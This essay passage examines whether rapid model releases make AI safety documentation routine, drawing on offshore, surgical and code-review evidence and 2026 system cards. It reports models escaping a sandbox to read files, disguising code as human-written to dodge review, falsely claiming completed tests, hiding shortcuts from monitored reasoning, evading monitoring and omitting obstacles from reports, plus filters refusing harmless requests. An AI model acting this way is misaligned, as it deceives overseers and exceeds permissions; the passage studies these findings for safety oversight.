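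The burst of re-issue also seems to have done some good. Companies told Burger that the new regulations had renewed attention to safety cases and removed some complacency. The evidence is weak, based on a few workshops and interviews, but it comes from people who had recently been required to reopen documents that HSE had already accepted. It supports the worry behind Haddon-Cave's twelfth fault, that a case nobody has to revise will sit on a shelf.

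### How much the schedule explains

The offshore experience provides almost no evidence about whether short deadlines ruin safety cases. Under the old rules, a company had up to three years between updates, which is plenty of time to think. An AI developer that releases a model every few weeks has far less time.

When HSE stopped requiring a new safety case every three years, it tested whether a regulator needs a complete new case on a fixed date even though the installation may have hardly changed. The results modestly favour less frequent re-issue, since none of the complaints HSE recorded in 2019 was that companies now submitted cases too seldom. But HSE still required a review every five years and its own acceptance of material changes, so the results don't support leaving an accepted case alone.

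The length of the cases and the box-ticking need another explanation. Every new legal requirement added pages, and so did the rule that a case must be self-contained. New legal requirements also lengthened American companies' annual reports. Issuing new versions less often does little to limit this growth, because each version must still cover just as much.

Moving effort away from documents also does not guarantee that people will look at the equipment. Offshore companies must have independent verifiers check the parts of an installation that prevent major accidents. HSE (2025) found that these verifiers often confirmed only that the company had carried out its assurance activities, not that the equipment was still in good condition. It found too that some companies were not following their own safety cases, particularly on installations near the end of their lives.

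## Are safety documents for frontier AI models becoming routine?

Under the old British rules, offshore operators had three years between safety cases. Companies that build the most capable AI models have weeks between releases, and they publish a system card with most releases. System cards are the closest thing to a safety case that anyone re-issues this quickly. If short release intervals turn safety work into ritual, the cards from 2026 should increasingly repeat one another and affect decisions less and less.

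### How often the models come out

Anthropic released at least eight major models between April and November 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for the first, Claude Mythos Preview, is dated 7 April. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 came out between that release and the latest pair, which was released on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The later models in the Mythos Preview line come in these two versions. Fable is open to anyone and blocks more requests about biology and hacking, while Mythos is for vetted organisations.

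The best source for Google is Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists when the company published or last updated each card. The table compares Anthropic's most powerful models with Google's Flash models.

| Models | Dates in 2026 | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 | 7 April, 9 June, 1 September, 9 November | 63, 84, 69 |
| Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | 19 May, 21 July, 13 August, 2 September | 63, 23, 20 |

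The true gaps between Google's dates may differ slightly, because an update replaces the original date. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 in the summer to GPT-6.2 in mid-November, with updates in August and October.

A ten-week release interval doesn't mean the staff had ten weeks to write the card. Most of the tests already exist, and a company can start testing before training ends. But if the same specialists at Anthropic work on both the Opus and Fable cards, they have to finish one about once a month.

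Developers have not always published a card on time. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, which critics called a breach of its promises to governments. By contrast, in 2026 OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.6 while the model was still in a limited preview. Google's list had no entry for Neon on 23 November, five days after Neon's release, though the company may have posted a card elsewhere first.

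### Two Fable cards, twelve weeks apart

Page counts that have circulated since July 2026 give 319 pages for Claude Fable, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. The Fable count is nearly right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, as revised on 25 June, ends on page 317. An earlier version probably had 319 pages, the length that Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* lists for an archived copy. The other two counts are unconfirmed. The Gemini count probably refers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a safety report separate from the model card, so it isn't a good comparison with the other two.

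Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 ends on page 212, a third shorter than its predecessor. It is still much longer than the card for Claude 4 a year earlier, which had 122 pages according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The contents lists of the two Fable cards show where the cuts fell:

| Section | Pages, Fable 5 (June) | Pages, Fable 5.1 (September) |
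|---|---|---|
| Front matter and introduction | 14 | 13 |
| Catastrophic risk evaluations | 42 | 31 |
| Cyber | 12 | 14 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | 18 |
| Agentic safety | 11 | 13 |
| Alignment assessment | 119 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 34 | 27 |
| Capabilities | 56 | 40 |
| Appendix | 11 | 7 |
| **Total** | **317** | **212** |

Two thirds of the lost pages came from the alignment assessment, where Anthropic examines whether the model behaves as intended. A shorter assessment isn't necessarily worse, as the 1,000-page offshore cases show, but this one covers the least understood risks.

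Both cards have nine numbered sections with the same titles in the same order, and the section on safeguards and harmlessness has the same 13 headings in each. A fixed layout makes it easier to compare models, but also easier to complete each section by rote.

Anthropic reused much of the introduction. The paragraph on crowd workers, for example, differs only by two commas and the word "as". In the account of training, "throughout the training process" became "in the course of training", and "substantial" post-training became "rigorous". None of this matters for safety, because the facts presumably hadn't changed. But because of the small rewordings, a search for identical text would miss some of the copying.

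Several tests that had their own sections in June have none in September, including tests of whether the model would refuse to help with safety research, whether it lied about its identity and whether it investigated problems lazily. Fourteen pages on evaluation awareness, the model's ability to tell when it is being tested, are also gone from the contents list. Shortening that coverage is serious because good behaviour in a test means less if the model knows it is a test. Some of this material may survive under broader headings, though, and Anthropic added other tests, such as one on attempts at hacking beyond the assigned task.

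Outside testing also takes up less of the contents list in the September card than in the June card. Apart from the introduction, the June card has nine headings about testing by outsiders, four of which name the UK's AI Security Institute. The September card has four, none of which names the institute. The Fable 5.2 card in November again has a section on the institute's tests. The executive summaries of the June and September cards both mention tests by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, but neither gives the number of days METR had, and neither reports that a deadline cut testing short.

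One test that Anthropic kept, which measures whether a model can run an online influence campaign on its own, was no longer very informative. In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated, meaning that scores have reached its ceiling, and because its targets are simulated people. That describes the test fairly, but if a low score would have counted as reassuring and a high score counts as inconclusive, the test can only support a release.

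### Mistakes in the cards

Anthropic lists corrections at the front of a revised card. The executive summary of the Fable 5 card first gave the alignment risk as "low", although the assessment had concluded "very low". Anthropic fixed this 16 days after publication. The original card also described a change to the grading of one capability test, but the published scores came from runs without that change. Anthropic removed a quotation from the Mythos Preview card the day after publication because it had come from an older model, Opus 4.6.

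The last two errors resemble the insulin pump's outdated bench test, since in each case the text and the evidence belong to different versions. They look like hurried work, but 300-page documents contain errors however much time is spent on them. The corrections also show that somebody kept checking after publication, which nobody did with the Nimrod safety case.

Reusing the reasoning is more consequential. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published on 24 July, argued largely by comparison. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that testing had found no new alignment concerns. This approach saves work and is sound as long as the earlier judgement holds.

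On 1 September, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Since the change was due to those incidents and not to a new ability in Fable 5.1, the uncertainty presumably extends to older models. If so, the July comparison for Opus 5 had a weaker basis than it seemed to.

### References to earlier cards

OpenAI and Google refer readers to an older document more often than they repeat its contents. OpenAI published one card with the preview of GPT-5.6 and another, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, with the full release. Their introductions are almost identical, except that the first lists five important things to know and the second lists six. For a new version in August, *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that OpenAI applied the same safeguards as before and points to the earlier card for details. It also contains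 OpenAI's first dedicated tests of how its models behave towards users under 18.

By late October, updating earlier safety documents had become common. Four of the eight latest items in *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's list of its safety documents, are addenda or updates to earlier work. One is an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card that covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card, published three months earlier, for the new model's known limitations, acceptable uses and evaluation approach. Google had announced a similar policy for its fuller safety reports in 2025, when a spokesperson told Fortune that they would come "once per model family". One critic objected that a model can behave very differently after further training. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, which is meant to give full results, listed only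 the report on Gemini 3 Pro.

When a safety document refers to an earlier one instead of copying its text, readers can see that the material is old, and the document is much shorter. But somebody still has to check that the new model has the same limitations as the old one, and readers can't tell from a one-line reference whether anyone did.

### A reader who skips the familiar parts

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who writes long reviews of these documents, offers some informal evidence of reviewer fatigue. In June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he skipped whatever had changed little because he had just read "very similar documents" for three other models. In September, in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, he again covered mainly the changes because the documents had become so frequent.

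Mowshowitz goes further in two reviews from November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he found no meaningful differences between the card's first section and earlier versions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), he wrote that much of OpenAI's card has to be there "in case something goes wrong" but looks exactly as one would expect, and he did his best to skip those parts.

Mowshowitz doesn't approve releases, so no model is released because he skipped part of a document. Skipping also leaves him time for the parts that matter. He still disputed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research, and cited a recent METR estimate that research inside Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would. Repetition may well help a reader like him, as it might help a small team of experts.

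Mowshowitz's more serious complaint is about how developers use their results. To test whether Mythos 5.2 could help with biological weapons, Anthropic had teams of experts use it on a demanding planning task. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model remained below its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, partly because none of the plans scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but he wanted to know what number would have changed the decision. He thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", though it usually decides well.

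Even a careful test can become a ritual if no plausible result would change what the people running it do. Expert judgement isn't a ritual in itself, and Anthropic may have had a clear idea of which results would worry it, but outsiders can't tell without a stated number.

### Findings a company would rather not publish

Many passages in the cards are not reassuring, which suggests that the cards are not pure ritual. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and may be harder to monitor. During outside testing, the model exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files it shouldn't have had. The Fable 5 card includes an example in which the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

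OpenAI has made similar disclosures. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. About two months later, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitoring in some tests, and more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work.

Google's best example of non-routine safety reporting concerns its own mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for discussing shortcuts. The model openly discussed 61% fewer of them, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the penalty had taught it partly to hide what it was doing. Google's staff had to notice this, measure it and decide to publish it, none of which a template requires.

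Disclosure has limits, however. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and some from OpenAI and Google. It says Anthropic reported several declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". In the most striking case, the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic published this result, but not in the executive summary.

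The charge is only partly fair. In the summary, Anthropic did mention worse handling of conversations about suicide and self-harm. Simula also listed weaker defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a model reads), while Anthropic reported the best result yet on one outside benchmark for it. Both findings could be correct if they come from different tests. Simula found the same pattern of declines in OpenAI's documents and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some areas.

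Where a finding appears matters because readers skim. Baxter's investors missed an honest change in what an annual report said about infusion pumps, and a sevenfold increase reported in one section of a 317-page card is at least as easy to miss.

### When an assessment changed a release

Candid reporting shows that people are still finding things, but not that their findings affect what the company does. The best evidence of such an effect is a release that the company delayed, altered or withheld.

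Anthropic's Mythos-class models are the clearest example of safety concerns affecting a release. Hart (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model Claude Fable* that Anthropic at first kept these models from the public because it thought the risk was too high. It released one to everybody in June, nine weeks after Mythos Preview, once it had new safeguards. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's filters would still block some harmless requests, and said it had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic would be unlikely to annoy paying customers in this way if its safety work were only a formality.

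OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 showed that the models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, so before release the company adjusted what they refuse. Mowshowitz thought this solved part of the problem. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began to monitor for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers' models used tools. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the computing power this requires as significant.

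OpenAI's conclusions have changed as well. It judged that no GPT-5.6 model had reached its highest risk level for cybersecurity, but that GPT-6.2 Astra had. Astra was also the first model released to the public that OpenAI judged to have reached its "High" level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI still released it, with stronger safeguards. The thresholds in these frameworks mostly determine which precautions a developer takes, so crossing one doesn't necessarily stop a release.

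The US government caused the most dramatic interruption of 2026. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic suspended access to it worldwide because of an emergency export-control directive that cited national security and barred foreign nationals from using the model. By 24 July Anthropic was again describing Fable 5 as generally available. The company's own assessment had supported the release, and officials disagreed within days, but too little information is public to tell whether they had seen a danger missing from the card.

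In none of these cases did a company cancel a release after finishing its assessment. The evidence is consistent with a process that still affects safeguards and access but rarely, if ever, whether a model is released. A strong process might produce the same pattern if developers fix most problems before the final assessment.

### Feakins, Habli and Morgan on "paper safety"

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), three researchers at the University of York, think that AI safety cases may also come too late. Their paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compares the research on safety cases for frontier AI with practice in older industries. They argue that much of that research treats a safety case as a justification for deployment, written after the model exists. The developer then calls the model safe because tests have found nothing bad.

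They compare AI models to aircraft. An aircraft is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, and the safety case records those decisions and the reasons for them. Manufacturers also run tests, such as whether an engine survives a bird strike, but nobody considers an aircraft safe just because it passed them. An AI developer would likewise start making and recording safety decisions before training. It might remove material about biological weapons from the training data, or consider whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read. It would then record which risks remained and who had accepted them.

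Feakins and colleagues warn that without this work, a safety case may amount to "paper safety" and simply confirm a decision. They don't accuse the researchers of wanting this, and they credit the evaluation methods with significant rigour. Their concern is similar to Kelly's about the "apologetic" safety case.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people think worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Leveson made a similar complaint about people who have to prove that a system is safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt's criticism applies to the AI version of safety cases, not to safety cases in general.

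The reply is true by definition, since a safety case that engineers use from the start does more than defend a conclusion, but it's less convincing as a prediction. Writers under pressure to ship would still favour a conclusion even if they started earlier. The military safety case system was supposed to cover an aircraft's whole life, and it still produced the flawed safety case for the Nimrod. Feakins and colleagues offer a worked diagram of a better argument, but no evidence that developers who followed their advice would find more hazards.

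Their argument is also about the research literature, so it may not apply to system cards. For example, Anthropic's cards include reviews of the training data, and Google's account of the accidental penalty describes a mistake during development.

Rapid releases may even reduce this problem. A card that comes too late to change one model can still influence the next, which may be only weeks away. In June, Anthropic gave examples of Mythos 5 claiming to have tested work it hadn't. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely to falsely claim to have finished a task. It isn't clear that the June findings caused the improvement, but with two years between releases, nobody could have acted on them so soon.

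### What outsiders can't see

Public documents show the result of a release decision but only some of the reasons for it. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of cards from four developers, argues that readers should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Where they can't, they have only a summary of the company's judgement, even if the document is otherwise candid.

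A card also doesn't show how many hours people spent on the hazards, whether the person who approved the release read the assessment, or what problems the writers found and fixed. Companies usually publish no card for a model they quietly abandon, so looking only at published cards makes any company's review seem more lenient than it is. Outside assessors such as METR now have deeper access to some developers, which may fill some of these gaps.

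Settling the question would require knowing how often a developer approves flawed models and how often it approves sound ones. Estimating these rates from real failures would take too long. Anthropic's 2026 pace is about 14 models a year. If 5% had a serious flaw, as in the earlier made-up example, it would take almost 30 years to collect 20 flawed models. By then the models, tests and reviewers would all have changed.

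A developer could get an answer much sooner by planting flaws. It could put a deliberately flawed model, or a test result from an older model, through its normal approval process without telling the reviewers, and record whether anyone objected. It would need to do the same with sound models for comparison. The developer could then repeat this as the release interval changed to see whether reviewers catch fewer flaws when releases come faster.

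As a less demanding step, developers could publish, before testing a model, which results would make them delay or change its release. Outsiders could then count how often a model had one of those results and check what the company did about it. This wouldn't catch dangers that nobody had thought to test for, but it would answer Mowshowitz's question about what number would have been high enough.

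## Which features of a fast release schedule do the damage?

Two developers can each release a model every month and run very different risks. One might finish its review in a week and hold the launch if reviewers object, while the other announces the date first and gives reviewers whatever time is left. The release interval also can't fully explain empty paperwork, since the Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and offshore cases still ran to 1,000 pages after Britain dropped the three-yearly updates.

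It helps to split a fast schedule into seven features that a company could change one at a time:

| Feature | How it does harm | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Interval shorter than the assessment takes | Reviewers drop the slowest checks | Fairly strong: patent examiners with fewer hours granted more |
| Launch date fixed before the review | Running out of time leads to approval | Suggestive: drug approvals near deadlines, in disputed data |
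| Overlapping releases | Reviewers divide their hours, and new cases lean on other new cases | Weak: correlations in software projects |
| Small visible differences between versions | Readers skip what looks familiar | Good for investors, anecdotal for safety documents |
| Long run of approvals | Reviewers stop expecting a serious flaw | Strong in visual search, untested on written arguments |
| Growing length | Later pages get less attention | Moderate, but slow schedules produce long documents too |
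| A decision that no finding could change | Nobody has a reason to look | Certain where it occurs, but nobody knows how often that is |

Several of these features don't require a fast schedule. A company with one release a year can still commit to a date too early, or let the safety case grow until nobody reads it.

### When the hours run out

A fast release schedule starts to do damage when it leaves reviewers too little time for a full review. Suppose a full review of a safety case takes 480 hours, and four reviewers can each spend 30 hours a week on it. If a release comes every eight weeks, they have 960 hours, twice what they need. With a release every two weeks, they have only 240 hours and have to skip half of the checking.

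This team could manage a full review every four weeks. Shortening the release interval from eight weeks to four would therefore use up its spare time but wouldn't force it to skip anything. Below four weeks, each cut reduces how much the team can check.

The team could also narrow the review. If a change affects only a quarter of the claims, checking those takes 120 hours. Another 60 hours might go on interactions, meaning ways in which the change could undermine a claim somewhere else. That makes 180 hours, which fits:

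| | Hours available | Hours needed | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review every eight weeks | 960 | 480 | 50% |
| Full review every two weeks | 240 | 480 | 200% |
| Narrow review every two weeks | 240 | 180 | 75% |
| Two narrow reviews in the same two weeks | 240 | 360 | 150% |

If a change affects a share *a* of the claims, then

hours needed = 480*a* + 60

and the review fits into two weeks as long as *a* is no more than 37.5%. Narrow reviews don't save work overall, though. Four of them in eight weeks take 720 hours, half as much again as one full review. The company spends more on checking in total, and whether it gets more safety for the money depends on whether the reviewers look in the right places.

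### When a narrow review is unsafe

The calculation assumes that somebody knows which quarter of the claims to check. Programmers are well placed to know this, because their tools show exactly which lines have changed. Even so, research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) suggests that they need to know the rest of the project to review a change well.

An experiment shows that when a change is large, reviewers struggle most with defects that involve several parts of the code. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, had 50 people, nearly all of them professional developers, review one small and two large changes to a text editor. The researchers had hidden defects in the code, including some that a reviewer could find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of it.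 The small change contained one defect of this kind, and 76% of the reviewers found it. In the two large changes, reviewers found 35% and 21% of such defects.

The insulin pump whose new dosing software drains the battery has a flaw of this kind. A reviewer with the whole safety case might miss it, and one who reads only the dosing claims has almost no chance of finding it, unless someone happens to notice it during the 60 hours for interactions.

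Narrowing the review is riskier still for AI models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, and that its risks shift with further training, the software around it and the setting. A developer that adds an output filter can probably name the claims this affects, but one that trains the model further can't name them until it has rerun the tests, so it has no sound basis for setting three quarters of the case aside. Lee and colleagues also point out that many applications run on another company's model, which may change without notice. The owner of such an application may not know there is anything to review.

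Narrow reviews can also miss the same parts of a case repeatedly. Four changes in eight weeks would take reviewers through the whole case if each affected a different quarter of the claims. But if all four affect the pump's dosing software, nobody reviews the rest, and an error that was there from the start could remain however careful each review was.

### Launch dates and overlapping releases

Time pressure isn't always bad for a review, and can evidently cut some waste. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a survey of research, describes an experiment in which people testing software by hand found fewer defects under time pressure, but more per hour. In another, people reviewing software requirements also found more per hour, and the fall in the total was not statistically significant. In a third, though, people buying software under time pressure concentrated on general topics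 and put less effort into details. A safety case can fail on a detail, such as which version of the software a test used.

A fixed launch date therefore does harm mainly when the launch goes ahead before the reviewers have finished. The studies of drug approvals and food inspections are consistent with this, but none compares reviews that can change the date with reviews that can't.

There is less research on overlapping releases. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites a finding that changes were more likely to introduce defects when reviewers had longer queues. This fits the last row of the capacity table, where two reviews that are each manageable alone need 150% of the team's time when they overlap. But difficult periods in a project both lengthen queues and produce more defects, so the longer queues may not have caused the defects.

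When releases overlap, a team may also have to base one safety case on an earlier one before anyone has much experience with the system the earlier case describes. Anthropic's argument for Opus 5, for example, rested on an assessment of Fable 5 that was about six weeks old. Incidents later made the company less certain, and a longer gap would have allowed more time to discover them.

### Familiar pages and long documents

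A small difference between two versions of a safety case is harmless if the systems differ just as little, but dangerous if the system has changed a lot. This can happen with software, but the reviewer at least has the changed lines. With a retrained model, the reviewer may see only the familiar headings and a slightly different score. Investors missed bad news in annual reports under similar conditions, but this may be weaker evidence about safety reviewers, because the investors had thousands of reports to choose from and no duty to read any of them.

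The evidence on long runs of approvals is mixed. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared code reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were more likely to miss a defect, but those who had reviewed the same file before were more likely to catch it, as were those who had often exchanged reviews with the code's author.

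This is almost the opposite of the result for factory auditors, perhaps because a programmer, like someone reviewing a safety case, has to know the system in detail to see what is wrong with it. However, the busiest reviewers may have received the hardest changes, so the study doesn't show that reviewing more made anyone worse.

The evidence on growing length includes an experiment. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (*First Come First Served*, 2022) looked at review comments on 219,476 proposed changes to popular software projects and found that files shown later received fewer comments. They then asked 106 people to review a change of five short files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for half of the reviewers. The odds of finding one defect, a mishandled special case, were 64% lower when its file came last. Position made no difference for the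 other defect, a missing command.

Five files of around 50 lines each make a very short document. If attention can fade over so little text, the last hundred pages of a long safety case are probably read poorly, though dividing the case among reviewers would avoid some of this. Faster releases don't necessarily make documents longer. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 was a third shorter than the one it had published twelve weeks earlier.

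### The case for releasing often

Many software engineers would say that the argument about rapid re-issue gets the risk backwards. In their experience, big, rare releases are more dangerous because too much changes at once for anyone to understand. Small, frequent releases give reviewers less to read, more practice and a better idea of which change caused a problem.

Research on the size of changes mostly supports them. In Baum and colleagues' experiment, reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and about 35% of those in the large ones. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites other studies in which larger changes got worse reviews, as well as a programmer who found anything over 50 lines too much to review well. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) also associates larger changes with less effective review.

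Tiredness partly explains the gap in the experiment, since everyone reviewed the small change first. Between the first large change and the second, the average review time fell from 30 minutes to 21, and the average number of defects found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. But even on the first large change, reviewers found only about 39% of the hidden defects. They spent about three minutes per hidden defect on both that change and the small one, so haste doesn't obviously explain the low rate.

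Reviewing a year's changes in small pieces doesn't guarantee that a company will find more of the flaws, though frequent releases would be much safer if it raised the share found from 35% to 59%. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues gave 14 people one change to a computer game that mixed two unrelated tasks, and gave another 14 the same change as two separate pieces. The first group found 20 defects in total and the second found 17, a difference that could easily be chance. The second group raised fewer false alarms, one instead of six.

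Fewer false alarms would help a company that ships often, because each one delays a sound release. But the experiment gives no evidence that people find more flaws when the same material is divided more neatly. It was small, the whole change took about 14 minutes to review, and everyone did it in one sitting. Monthly releases would spread the pieces over a year, and neither experiment tested that.

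Practice may matter more than size. Research cited in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) found that reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found, while process changes had a negligible effect. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* mentions a study in which the share of useful comments rose over a reviewer's first year. A team that reviews one safety case a year would take a long time to learn as much.

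Mozilla moved its Firefox browser to rapid releases in 2011. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) summarises a comparison of Firefox versions from before and after the switch, which found that bugs after release did not increase significantly and were fixed faster. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) reports that developers of Eclipse, a programming tool, also fixed bugs faster after moving from yearly to quarterly releases.

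This counts against the idea that speed by itself ruins quality. But Firefox users also ran into bugs sooner after they started the program, and fixes did not reach them any faster, because finished fixes still had to wait to be included in a release.

Software companies also rely on users to find many of the bugs. This is acceptable for a browser crash, which does little harm, but not for an insulin pump failure that could injure a patient at home. Some AI failures also do little harm and are quick to correct, such as a model refusing too many harmless questions, and frequent releases probably help with those. They help much less with rare and severe failures, where even the first occurrence would do unacceptable harm.

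### Does repetition make a ritual?

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is among the most repetitive safety checks. In every operation, the team goes through its 19 items in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. If repetition alone turned a safety check into a ritual, the checklist should quickly stop working.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), the first international study of the checklist, compared patients at eight hospitals around the world before and after the checklist was introduced. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

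The Canadian province of Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced checklists. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that was not statistically significant. The odds of death could have fallen by as much as 20%, but the data rule out anything like the halving in the first study.

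The amount of repetition doesn't explain the difference very well. The first study covered about 490 patients per hospital after the checklist came in. The typical Ontario hospital carried out 633 operations in the three months studied. That period ended six months after the hospital adopted the checklist, so staff hadn't had years to grow bored with it.

The contrast with Scotland also counts against repetition as the cause of the damage. The Scottish health service made the checklist mandatory too, but as part of a national safety programme that gave staff a lot of support. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients, with no such improvement among patients who did not have surgery. Other parts of the programme may have caused some of the fall.

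Lack of engagement is a better candidate. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations, but such figures can be badly wrong. For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) watched video of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital. Staff had recorded 89% of the checklist items as done but had actually done 47%. If Ontario's hospitals were similar, their staff skipped about half the checklist in many operations.

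Surgeons still disagree about how much engagement explains the surgical checklist's results. In the debate *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande argued that the checklist works when hospitals introduce it properly. They pointed to South Carolina, where hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training cut deaths by 22%. The raw death rate fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at those 14 hospitals and rose from 3.5% to 3.71% at the other 44 (Mathias, 2017).

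David Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that hospitals which volunteer for a demanding programme and finish it differ from the rest in many other ways. The same problem affects a Dutch study in which patients did much better if staff had completed the whole checklist, because staff are more likely to skip items in an emergency. Ontario required no formal team training, but nearly all of its hospitals told the researchers that they had prepared with some special intervention or educational programme.

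The surgical evidence is fairly good that repetition alone doesn't cause ritual, but it only suggests that engagement is the cure. Engagement may also wear off. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* describes a study in which the death rate fell from 2.7% to 1% nine months after team training, then was back up to 1.5% a year later. If the rise wasn't due to chance, repetition could still do harm slowly where nobody renews the effort.

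The evidence about the paperwork is clearer. Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, observed 51 operations at a large hospital that had to report its checklist use to the Ontario government. Nurses often ticked every box on the compliance form in advance, in one case while the team was still putting the patient to sleep. This included the box for the discussion at the end of the operation, though that discussion rarely took place. The form had a "no" option, but most nurses did not see it as a real choice. An empty box came back to them weeks later as an error to correct, and challenging a surgeon could be unpleasant.

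The form had fully become a compliance ritual, because the nurses would fill it in the same way whatever the team did. They had filled it in at every operation, but this repetition need not have been the cause, since a nurse using the form for the first time would have been under the same pressure to tick "yes".

A safety review becomes a ritual if the company will launch on the announced date whatever the reviewers find, because approval is then no evidence that the release is safe. This could happen even at a developer with one release a year, and neither more time nor more reviewers would fix it.

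## Can a safety case be kept current without a new one for every release?

A team with two weeks between releases can review only part of its safety case each time, so it has to know which part to review. Engineers have proposed several ways to avoid writing a new case for every release. A company can divide the case into modules and rewrite only the ones a change affects. It can monitor the system and revise the case when it finds a problem. Or it can publish a report every few months covering all its systems. British offshore operators already keep one case for the life of an installation and revise it after a material change, but a platform changes far less often than an AI model.

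### Dividing the case into modules

In a modular safety case, each module covers one part of the system or one kind of hazard, and its authors write down what it needs from the others. The insulin pump's battery module might include the claim that the battery lasts 24 hours, provided the rest of the pump draws no more than 20 milliamps. The dosing module might include the claim that the pump never gives an overdose, provided the power stays on.

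When the dosing software changes, the team re-examines the dosing module and checks the new software against the other modules' conditions. If the software draws 30 milliamps, it violates the battery module's condition, and the team has to reopen that module too. If every condition still holds, the other modules stay as they are. With 200 claims split equally among ten modules, a change confined to one module requires the team to recheck 20 claims and the other modules' conditions.

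*Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* (Mirzaei, Cârlan et al., 2022) describes modules as a way to cope with complex systems that change often. Somebody still has to work out what each change affects. Safety cases become hard to maintain as systems grow, so *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (Ankit, Khoshmanesh et al., 2019) presents a method for identifying the affected areas.

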